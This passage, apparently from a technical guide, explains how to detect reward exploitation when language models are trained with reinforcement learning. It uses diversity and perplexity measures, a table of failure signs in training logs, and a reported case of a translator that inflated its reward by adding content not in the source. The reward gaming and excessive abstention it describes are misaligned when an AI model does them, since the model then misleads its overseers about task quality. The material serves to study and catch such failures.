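Counting distinct outputs can reveal a narrow strategy, such as the negotiator's five sentences. For longer texts, the share of n-grams that are distinct is more useful, because two stories that differ in only a few words still count as distinct outputs. Ye and colleagues found that when they trained a model with rewards but without prior examples of reasoning, three templates made up about 73% of its reasoning for Chinese-to-English translation. Some tasks need little variety, so the developer should compare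 these measures with the same measures for the starting policy and for human text.

Plotting reward against perplexity for each saved version of the model, as in the booking experiments, shows how much less ordinary its language becomes as reward rises. If a small gain in reward comes with a large rise in perplexity, an earlier version may be better.

### What failures look like in training logs

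The reward can rise during most of these failures, so the log should include other measurements. Entropy, in the table, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Failure | Reward curve | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| No learning signal | Flat | Most groups contain identical rewards |
| Fragments or padding under an n-gram score | Rises | Lengths approach a limit, or more outputs end in words such as "a" and "with" |
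| Gamed metric or judge | Rises | An outside judge's ratings stall or fall, or more outputs are in the wrong language |
| Language drift | Rises | Perplexity rises, and success falls with people or a new listener |
| Collapse into a few outputs | Rises, then levels off | Entropy and the number of distinct outputs fall, and repetition increases |
| Too much abstention | Approaches the reward for abstaining | The share of questions answered falls towards zero |
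| One reward dominates a sum | Total rises | The other rewards stay flat or fall |
| Supervised and task objectives conflict | May look normal | Their gradients point in opposite directions, and language quality drops suddenly |

No single sign of reward exploitation is reliable. In an early experiment, Li and colleagues trained a subtitle translator on a reward model that had been 99.5% accurate on data like its training data. The reward rose steadily and the output lengths looked normal, but the policy added content that was not in the source and did worse than supervised training. A developer should therefore read a fixed sample of outputs at regular intervals, including the highest-scoring ones, where exploits are most likely to appear. The developer should also use the outside checks to decide when to stop training, because the training reward may keep rising long after the text starts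 to get worse.
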